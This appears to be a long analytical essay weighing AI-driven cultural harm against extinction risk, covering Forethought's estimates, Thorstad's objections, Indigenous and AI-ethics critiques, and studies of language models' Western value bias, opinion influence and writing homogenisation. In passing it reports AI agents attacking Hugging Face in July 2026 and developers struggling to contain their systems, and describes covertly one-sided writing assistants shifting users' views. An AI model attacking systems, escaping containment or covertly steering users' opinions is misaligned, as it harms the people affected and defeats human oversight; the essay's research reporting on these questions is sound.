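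Forethought's own figures leave the balance uncertain, and MacAskill's cautious conclusion is easier to defend than the figures it rests on. Forethought guesses that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as that of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures put flourishing ahead by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, which is much more than "the same ballpark". But survival comes out about five times ahead if the ratio of scale is 1.9, the lowest in the table that still favours flourishing, and the other guesses are those least favourable to flourishing.

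Time is another difficulty, because AI safety took many years to become an established field and a new field might need just as long. Forethought accepts that such work looks better if AI that matches human abilities is at least three years away.

Its main reason for hope is that preventing an AI takeover once seemed hopeless too, until researchers began working on small versions of the problem with the systems they had. People could now study which values to give current AI models, settle who owns asteroid minerals before anyone claims whole planets, or study how AI affects the way people form beliefs. The last of these is closest to misaligned culture. Forethought warns that people might use AI to entrench their existing beliefs, or adopt false ideas because they are persuasive, but it also thinks that present worries about AI's effect on public reasoning are often exaggerated.

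The comparison with AI safety is only partly reassuring. It shows that a neglected subject can attract money and talented people, but not that they have made a takeover much less likely. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that developers still have trouble containing their own systems.

The claim of neglect is also weaker for culture than for MacAskill's other examples. Forethought argues that people already have strong reasons to pay for survival, while there is no such demand for good laws about distant galaxies. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so cutting the risk of a disaster that would kill all Americans by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth over $1 trillion. One commenter in the debate objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that few of these movements think about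 a world in which very capable AI is common. He is probably right, but schools, churches and political parties already put enormous effort into shaping values, and a new project would have to compete with all of them.

### Who decides which values are better

Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one. He said that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. A reformer who made the world's values permanent in 1925 might have preserved ideas about race and women that most people today reject.

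MacAskill agrees that committing to one vision would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for a state he calls viatopia, from which society can guide itself towards an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions after careful reflection. This answers much of Tremlett's worry, since a society that keeps its options open can correct its founders' errors. But viatopia is not neutral, because a community that thinks it wrong to debate its sacred beliefs openly would have to give something up. With viatopia as the goal, the priority for culture becomes protecting people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, rather than spreading any particular set of values. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want.

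A more radical objection is that nobody can tell whether the distant future will be good or bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. If people know nothing about what life will be like in a million years, a good future and a bad one seem equally likely, and the expected value of the far future falls to zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives of the people it saved. In MacAskill's model, F would be zero, so raising S would add nothing. Raising F would still help in principle, but nobody would know how to do it.

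Complete ignorance seems too strong a conclusion. Someone who can't predict an election in 2031 can still know that a permanent dictatorship would probably be worse than a society that can change its rulers. The preprint also considers a weaker, more plausible form of ignorance, which reduces the value of the far future without removing it.

Some participants in the debate thought that the future would contain more suffering than happiness. If they are right, F is negative, and making survival more likely makes things worse on average. Forethought assumes that F is positive. Pessimists have even more reason than MacAskill to work on values, since on their view a better culture might make survival worth having.

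### Future people and discounting

MacAskill's large totals assume that it is good for happy people to come into existence. One commenter in the debate disagreed and saw no particular loss if humanity died out in 500 years instead of 600, because the people who would have lived in the extra century would never exist to miss it. David Mathers replied that one can value future lives without accepting that every extra happy life adds the same value. For example, each extra life might add less as the number of happy people grows.

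This disagreement weakens the case for survival more than the case for flourishing. Extinction would still kill more than eight billion people, but on the commenter's view, people who are never born would lose nothing. Cultural change would affect how well life goes for people who do exist, and there could be a vast number of them if humanity survives. Michael St Jules, who also sees no value in creating people for their own sake, gave this as his reason for putting better futures first.

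Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. MacAskill says his view still matters on timescales much shorter than trillions of years.

Someone who discounts the future should be less impressed by MacAskill's totals, but should take a temporary cultural harm more seriously relative to extinction. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the next hundred years contain about 63% of the discounted value of even an endless future. In the formula for cultural harm, a harm that lasts one century therefore has a *t* of 0.63 instead of almost zero. With *q* and *d* at 0.1 and S at 0.8, it equals an extinction risk of about 0.5 percentage points.

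### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who work on existential risk often exaggerate the value of reducing it. In the podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses two mistakes, which are confusing the risk in a single period with the total risk over all time and ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after one threat is removed. Preventing a pandemic this century does not guarantee that humanity will survive another million years, because later wars and diseases could still destroy it. If the risk of extinction were 20% in each century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries.

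His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* concludes from this that removing this century's risk is no more valuable when the risk is high than when it is low. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth one unit and that the risk never changes. At 20% a century, the future has an expected value of 4 units. Removing all the risk from this century, but not from later ones, would raise that value to 5. At 1% a century, it would raise the value from 99 to 100. The gain is one unit in both cases.

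The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. Surviving it would give humanity access to a very long future. Mathers suggests that the risk could fall this far if people settled other stars, since no single disaster could easily reach every settlement. He sees at least a 25% chance that the risk would fall below one in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion. He also warns that people might never expand this way, because nobody on Earth would gain much from distant colonies. Thorstad doubts the risk will fall so far. A theory about events after this century is also difficult to test now.

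These objections weaken MacAskill's comparison less than they weaken the claim that survival has astronomical value. His model assumes that present actions can't change the chance of surviving later centuries, and that this chance multiplies both gains equally. If the chance is small, both gains shrink, but their ratio stays about the same.

They make a larger difference to cultural harms that eventually end, because *t* is a share of the future, not a number of years. With a 20% risk in every century, a humanity that survives this one can expect about five centuries, including this one. A harmful culture lasting a hundred years would take up a fifth of that expected future. With *q* and *d* still at 0.1, it would be equivalent to an extinction risk of 0.16 percentage points, about twice the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear weapons.

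## The view that present cultural harm should not be ranked against extinction

All these calculations turn cultural harm into a quantity comparable with a risk of extinction. Some AI ethics researchers, anthropologists and Indigenous scholars object to the comparison itself. They argue that cultural harm is happening now while extinction is conjecture, that the harm falls on groups with little say in how companies build AI, and that no death count can express the loss of a language or a way of life. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

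### Harm that is already happening

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They called the risks in the letter hypothetical and wanted regulators to deal with harms already under way, such as worker exploitation and data theft. Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR made a similar case against the 2023 statement on extinction in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in health care.

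Most of these are not cultural harms, and the list doesn't establish that AI is damaging anyone's culture. Indigenous representatives give more relevant examples. In the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to a UN expert body, Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku said that others were already scraping and compiling Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces without consent. Aluki Kotierk, then chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, warned in Global Issues' *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) that AI trained on biased data can erase Indigenous languages and "risks becoming a new form of colonization".

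The argument from certainty is weaker for culture than for wrongful arrests. The Caucus describes something that is already happening, while Kotierk is partly describing a danger. Languages were disappearing long before chatbots, and *Redefining technology for indigenous languages* (2025) identifies colonisation and globalisation as the main causes. AI may also help. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said in *Side event for Permanent Forum 2026* that it could make her people's languages more accessible where there are too few language experts, provided that Indigenous peoples are central to its development.

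A certain harm does not always matter more than a larger, uncertain one. Suppose a town has a school roof that leaks and a dam with a 1% chance of bursting this year and drowning 5,000 people. The dam's expected loss is 50 deaths, and the town would be foolish to ignore the dam just because only the leak is certain. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature against talk of an AI "doomsday", sums up the principle that a big enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability.

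There are still good reasons to favour a problem that people can see. People can identify where present cultural harm occurs and check whether a remedy has worked, whereas nobody has an agreed way to assess the risk of extinction from AI. If a large enough imagined disaster could justify any expense, people could win every argument about money by imagining something worse.

But much of the dispute is about probability. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety differ most deeply over how likely AI is to escape control. Many in AI ethics consider this risk negligible in the foreseeable future. People who believe this can compare present harms with extinction by expected loss and still put present harms first. Their estimate has become harder to defend since 2023. In July 2026, for example, AI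 agents attacked Hugging Face, although the attack provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Bender also thinks that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her from a BBC article as saying that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply that they are only giving a warning and that safety is a priority both now and later. We cannot judge whether a warning is true from a company's motive for giving it, but it would matter if such warnings drew attention away from other harms.

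Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All the participants were Americans except for 1,500 people in Britain in the May experiment. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May they instead rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and in June they gave all three ratings.

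Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In two of the experiments, headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

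| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

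Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the idea of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about immediate harms, at least for the next few minutes.

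The experiments cannot show what happens to funding or legislation. A participant can rate every problem nine out of ten, but foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint as mainly about neglect of present harms by regulators, academics and funders, and the experiments did not study people in those roles. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. The immediate harms that worried participants most included bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so we can learn little from the results about concern for endangered languages or ways of life.

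### Harm to people with little say

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her complaint is about who suffers as well as when. If an AI service slightly helped 100 million people and badly harmed a community of 5,000, the global total could be a net gain that hides the community's loss.

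People who hold this view often have prioritarian or egalitarian values. A prioritarian gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, and an egalitarian objects to inequality itself. Bristow and colleagues find such values in AI ethics, whereas AI safety researchers mainly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

Excluding the people a system harms can make the harm harder to correct. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". For example, software that predicts crime from past arrests may satisfy both its developer and the police, while the neighbourhoods it affects most have the least opportunity to correct its errors. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*,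 think exclusion begins earlier, because AI research rests on Western ideas of knowledge that leave out many other ways of understanding the world.

An injustice can be a priority without being large. Courts try a single murder even when a heart disease programme would save more lives for the same money, because the state owes justice to the victim. Similarly, a company that took a small community's oral histories without permission owes it a remedy, whatever the risk of nuclear war. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, describes this principle as data sovereignty, under which communities own their data and control how it is used.

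This establishes a duty for the company, but it does not show that a government or charity that had no part in the wrong should treat that wrong as comparable to pandemics. Governments may still have to enforce the duty. Extinction risks are also unjust. In the largest famine estimates, a nuclear war would starve people in countries that took no part in it and had no say over the weapons. Future generations also have no say in the risks taken now. Concern for people without power therefore supports work on both kinds of harm.

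Some scholars think the literature on extinction has its own bias about whose future matters. Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, argue that popular accounts of global catastrophe are meant to secure "white futures" rather than everyone's. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* is milder, accepting that existential risks deserve some attention but questioning whether they should come first, since AI-driven disruption of public debate could do much more damage in the global South. These criticisms are useful when funders all come from a few rich countries, but they are weaker as criticisms of the risks themselves, because an engineered pandemic would kill people of every nation. According to *Apocalypse from Below*, some political theorists now defend the idea of apocalypse against its critics.

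### Losses that a death count leaves out

*Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), by Kyle Whyte, is about climate change rather than AI. Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, objects to stories that treat the collapse of a society as something still to come. Indigenous peoples in North America have already been through forced relocation, the loss of familiar species and cultural disintegration. In the 19th century, some Potawatomi had to move from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. The climate there was different, and they lost many of their relationships with plants and animals. Whyte and the policy analyst Preston Hardison compare losing access to an important plant to the extinction of that plant, even though the species survives.

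The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a similar loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, said of the time after the buffalo disappeared, "After this nothing happened." A Crow warrior used to show courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat behind it. Once the Crow lived on a reservation and no longer went to war, planting a stick no longer counted as brave. On Lear's reading, the Crow had survived but had lost the way of life that gave such acts their meaning.

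Will Kymlicka argues more generally in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a culture is valuable to its members because people need options to be free, and a culture both provides options and makes them meaningful. Jeremy Waldron had objected in 1992 that people can build good lives from pieces of many cultures, so they do not need any particular one. Kymlicka replies that most people are too closely tied to their own culture for others to expect them to give it up. He compares leaving one's culture to taking a vow of poverty, which some people choose but nobody should have to accept.

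Kymlicka also distinguishes the loss of a culture from a change in its character. French-speaking Quebec changed enormously in the 1960s, when the Catholic Church lost much of its power, but its people made the changes in their own language and institutions. By this standard, a chatbot that made young Indians more likely to choose their own spouses would not destroy Indian culture. It would be more worrying if people came to discuss marriage only with the chatbot, in English. Kymlicka shows that culture matters a great deal, but he explains its worth by what it does for individuals, which gives no reason to think it can't be compared with other benefits.

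In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) gives a reason not to rank present cultural harm against extinction. She draws on Martha Nussbaum's argument that some goods differ in kind and that a common scale distorts them. A new friend who is equally useful does not replace an old one, and no other territory can replace the place where a people's memories and obligations belong. Timing can also be part of what makes something valuable, since repaying a gift at once turns it into a sale.

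One of her examples supports a different conclusion. In the 18th century, German foresters began planting trees in regular rows and clearing the undergrowth to produce more timber. This worked at first, but the soil grew poorer and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. People noticed the damage only generations later. The foresters had not accounted for things that timber itself depended on. This is a good reason to measure more carefully and to preserve variety, but it does not show that a forest's benefits cannot be compared.

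### Dividing a budget between unlike losses

Philosophers have a more exact test of whether two goods share a scale. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a government can either save a language or build a clinic that will save 20 lives, and careful people cannot say which is better. If the two were equally good, a clinic that saved 21 lives would be better than saving the language. If people still cannot say which is better, the two were probably not equally good. A sceptic could answer that people don't know the values precisely enough.

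Incommensurable goods can sometimes be compared. Ruth Chang points out that even if nobody can rank Mozart against Michelangelo, both were clearly more creative than a terrible painter. Similarly, human extinction is worse in every respect than the loss of one language, because it would end that language and all others.

The difficulty comes when a small chance of extinction competes with a likely cultural loss. People speak about 7,000 languages today, and Lindell Bromham and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 1,500 could fall out of use by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave extinction from any cause a 6% probability by the same date:

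Expected loss from extinction, in languages: 6% × 7,000 = 420

Expected loss from extinction, in lives: 6% × 8 billion = 480 million

Counted in languages, ordinary language loss is more than three times as large as the risk of extinction. Counted in lives, extinction is far worse, because a language can disappear without anyone dying. The order of the two depends on the unit, and arithmetic cannot choose the unit. (This illustration does not measure harm from AI, whose share of language loss nobody knows.)

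A budget holder who does not rank these losses against each other can still reserve some money for each kind and rank projects only within each part. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has used a version of this called worldview diversification. It makes most sense when each extra dollar does less good than the last. A country that spends $100 million on pandemics might lose little by moving $2 million to recording the last speakers of a language, who will have died in twenty years. Governments can also make those who cause a harm, such as developers, pay for it, so that compensating a community does not compete with vaccines for public money.

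An economist might object that any such division still compares the two goods. If the $2 million would have saved ten lives, the government has implicitly valued the language at ten lives or more. Raz could reply that choosing one of two incommensurable goods does not imply that it is better. That is fair for a single choice, but over many years a government should be able to explain why it saved one language and refused to save another at half the cost. Incommensurability allows a range of reasonable budgets, but it would be hard to defend spending nothing on pandemics, or nothing on a language that a small grant could save.

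### When a poor fit with local norms is an advantage

Some local norms oppress people, and an AI model that fitted them perfectly would help to enforce them. This complicates the argument so far, which has treated a mismatch between AI and local culture as a harm. Orlowski and colleagues note that researchers adapt tests of cultural alignment from surveys, one of which asks whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree, a model could improve its score by agreeing too.

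Susan Moller Okin made the wider objection in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, arguing that many cultures control women most strictly at home, where outsiders rarely look, and that older men often speak for the whole group. Governments can also claim to speak for a culture. Gardels reports in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that in 2023 China's internet regulator told developers that AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values" and must not subvert state power. A foreign model that broke this rule would be culturally misaligned by the regulator's standard, but a Chinese dissident might find it more useful for that reason.

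Asking the people concerned does not always solve the problem, because disadvantaged people may learn to expect less than they deserve. Bristow and colleagues call this preference adaptation. A woman who says she is content to obey her husband may mean it, or she may never have had another option.

Pluralists, who think that several ways of life can be good, do not have to defend every custom. Kymlicka supports protecting a minority from the larger society's decisions but opposes restrictions that a group uses to stop its own members from questioning its customs. On this principle, a community could refuse to let a company train AI on its recordings but could not require a chatbot to hide information about universities from the community's daughters. The critics of extinction talk do not ask for obedience to local custom either. DAIR, for example, includes women forced to wear specific clothing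 among the people who should have a say over AI.

A model's foreign bias is also an unreliable way to free people. The same individualism that leads it to encourage a wife to keep her job might lead it to tell a contented widow to move out of her son's house. Orlowski and colleagues want a model to respond to what each user says about her situation and wants from the conversation. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected communities can contest a developer's decisions.

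These replies answer most of the objection, but they are not neutral between cultures, because they favour a user over her elders when the two disagree. Some elders would call that preference a Western value, and a pluralist has to defend it openly as a moral commitment. Favouring the user also limits what tests of cultural bias can contribute to any ranking of risks. A gap between a model's answers and a country's average opinion may harm one user and help another, so adding up the gaps would not measure the total harm.

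## How far AI is changing cultures so far

All four views of cultural misalignment depend on the argument that AI can harm people by changing their culture. For that to happen, models have to favour some values over others, their users have to move towards those values, enough people have to move for a whole society to change, and the change has to leave them worse off. The first step has the best evidence, which is the gaps between models' answers and survey averages, and the evidence becomes weaker with each later step.

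### The values that models express

Many tests of models' values borrow questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in 120 countries and territories about subjects such as religion, family and trust. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the ten questions on which a well-known map of the world's cultures is based. One axis of the map runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as gender equality and tolerance of foreigners. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The team told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as an average human being, and placed the models' answers on the map beside those of 107 countries and territories.

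All five models' survey answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models' answers evidently did not represent humanity as a whole. But the researchers asked every question in English, and warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested ten American and Chinese models in 20 languages, using a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They therefore measured how well models imitate a culture, whereas Tao and colleagues measured which values models express by default. The imitations of different countries were much more alike than the real countries are. To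 judge their accuracy, the team calculated:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ model's distance from the country

A model that always gave the global average for every country would score 1. Averaged over all the models, the United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, including China at 0.87 and Bangladesh at 0.59. For those 15 countries, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. Even the Chinese models matched American culture better than Chinese culture.

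Companies have since replaced most of these models. Jeripity Venkata tested some newer ones and found that, on a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), their advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey benchmarks. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the benchmark, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. Writing in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, so it is not a reliable fix.

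The size of these gaps means little by itself. Jeripity Venkata subtracted survey averages from grades that two other language models had given, and nobody has shown that a 3 on one scale equals a 3 on the other. Even Germany, a Western country, had a gap of 0.68, almost as large as India's. Differences between topics are more informative, and a single label such as "Western" hides them. The models encouraged independence in marriage, but they were more deferential than the surveys predicted when a user wanted to challenge a manager.

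### How stable the survey answers are

Models' answers can change for reasons unrelated to culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five leading models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The paper also re-examined an earlier study that had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings disappeared when the models could answer that they were indifferent.

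Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping exercise with 12 models. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers is larger than the usual difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 42% of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, and GPT-4o failed the test on six out of ten questions. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 map units, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the study by Tao and colleagues.

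This is a serious objection to ranking models by their cultural bias, but a weaker one to the claim that models in general lean towards Western values. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even though that answer was far from Jordan's. Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten, including the Chinese ones, were all on its self-expression side. So there is fairly good evidence for the direction of the bias, but not for its exact size in any one model.

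### Whether users change their minds

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant argued in favour of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

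The effect size was *d* = 0.22, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary within a group). If answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the assisted group would be more favourable than one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. The critical assistant had a similar effect (*d* = 0.19). Even among users whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

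The experiment shows that people can absorb a model's opinion without realising it. But the researchers designed the assistant to be one-sided, the task took about six minutes, and they measured opinions in the same session. So the results do not show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's views, or whether the change would last until the next day.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without help, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

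| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program guessed the writer's country correctly, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians' average time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |

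The rise in similarity corresponds to *d* = 0.44. Texts also became more alike within each country, so some of the effect probably came from everyone using the same assistant. But AI moved Indians' writing towards Americans' natural style more than the reverse. The result for emails is striking because they contained few references to food or festivals. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program's 60% is only a little better.

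The study was small, and its test of similarity treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the result is less certain than its very low P-value suggests. Agarwal and colleagues also measured what people wrote, not what they believed. One participant's AI-assisted account of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned sweets and family gatherings, while another participant, who wrote without AI, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi. The first participant may well have worshipped her too but accepted the assistant's more general phrases.

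Reading AI-written text may be enough to affect people's opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results about disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none did. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle did.

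Experiments on persuasion better show how long such effects last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political conversations with AI on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

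Both teams had told the AI to persuade people, so these effects are probably larger than those of a model that merely leans towards individualism. But someone might ask such a model for advice hundreds of times. The most important unanswered question about individual users is whether many slight influences add up or people learn to discount them.

### Signs of change in whole populations

The clearest change so far is in vocabulary. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words that chatbots use often, such as "delves", suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. It estimated that scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

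Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers, like writers, had begun to use words that chatbots favor, such as "delve," more often. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. Either way, the finding concerns style, and someone who says "delve" more often can hold the same beliefs about God and marriage as before.

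If different models give similar answers, people could also receive the same ideas whichever model they choose. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' answers to open-ended requests from real users, which have no single correct answer. Repeated answers from the same model and answers from different models were so alike that the paper described the similarity as a long-term threat to human creativity. This matters because, in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, a culture stops improving if AI removes too much variation.

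Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found weaknesses in this evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* judged similarity by comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. By that standard, any two metaphors about time will look similar when compared with a soup recipe, even if they share only their topic. Using a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the similarity came from answering the same request, but some remained. They also disputed the leading example in *Artificial Hivemind*, the claim that models' metaphors about time fell into only two groups. They found that different instructions could make answers more varied, and left open whether the hivemind is real.

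It would be more useful to compare models' answers with answers people write to the same requests, since people also rely on familiar metaphors. Even if models' answers are less varied than people's, they change a culture only if people adopt them in place of something more varied.

### The earlier trend in values

Any effect of AI on values would come on top of changes that began long before chatbots. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) used World Values Survey data from 76 countries and found that their values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. The divergence was greatest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from much of the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

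This divergence counts against the assumption that global media had already made the world's values uniform. It also casts some doubt on Robin Hanson's claim that educated people across the world now share many of the same norms, although educated people could grow more alike while national averages moved apart. If AI pulls everyone towards Western values, it will reverse a trend that television, Hollywood films and the early internet did not prevent.

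If countries' values keep diverging, cultural bias in models could also get worse without any change in the models. Models lean towards self-expression values, on which countries have diverged most, so a model with the values of a rich Western country would fit users elsewhere less and less well.

The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they provide a baseline but no evidence about the effect of chatbots. Later surveys may still miss a real effect. Suppose that a fifth of a country's adults used an assistant as one-sided as the one that raised support for social media by 10 percentage points, and that 40% of the effect lasted:

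10 points × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points

No study has yet shown that AI has changed the values of a whole country. A national survey of 1,200 people has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so it would probably not detect a small change. If small effects built up over ten years, a survey might detect the total, but researchers would then have to separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that had happened in those years.

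### Whether anyone is worse off

None of these studies of bias, writing, opinions or vocabulary measured whether a cultural change caused by AI had made people's lives worse, and some of their results suggest benefits. Indians who wrote with AI finished about 35% faster, though they gained less from each suggestion than Americans did. People who gave up a false conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot were probably better off, even though their beliefs changed far more than a slightly biased writing assistant would have changed them. The size of a change in opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether it did harm.

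Some researchers have measured well-being, but not as a result of cultural change. In a 2025 experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how much to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

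The closest evidence of a harmful culture comes from social media, where AI recommendation systems choose much of what people see. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much money they would want in exchange for quitting TikTok for four weeks. The average user wanted $59 to quit on their own, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, quit together. Apparently, many students used TikTok because their friends did and would have preferred a campus without it.

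This fits what Kulveit and colleagues mean by misaligned culture, because a practice had spread even though many participants wished it hadn't. The students also judged the effect on themselves, so outsiders didn't have to decide whether people's tastes had harmed them. But the study measured the value of a whole platform, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the recommendation system and how much from photographs of parties that other students had attended.

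### The distance to a harm of global size

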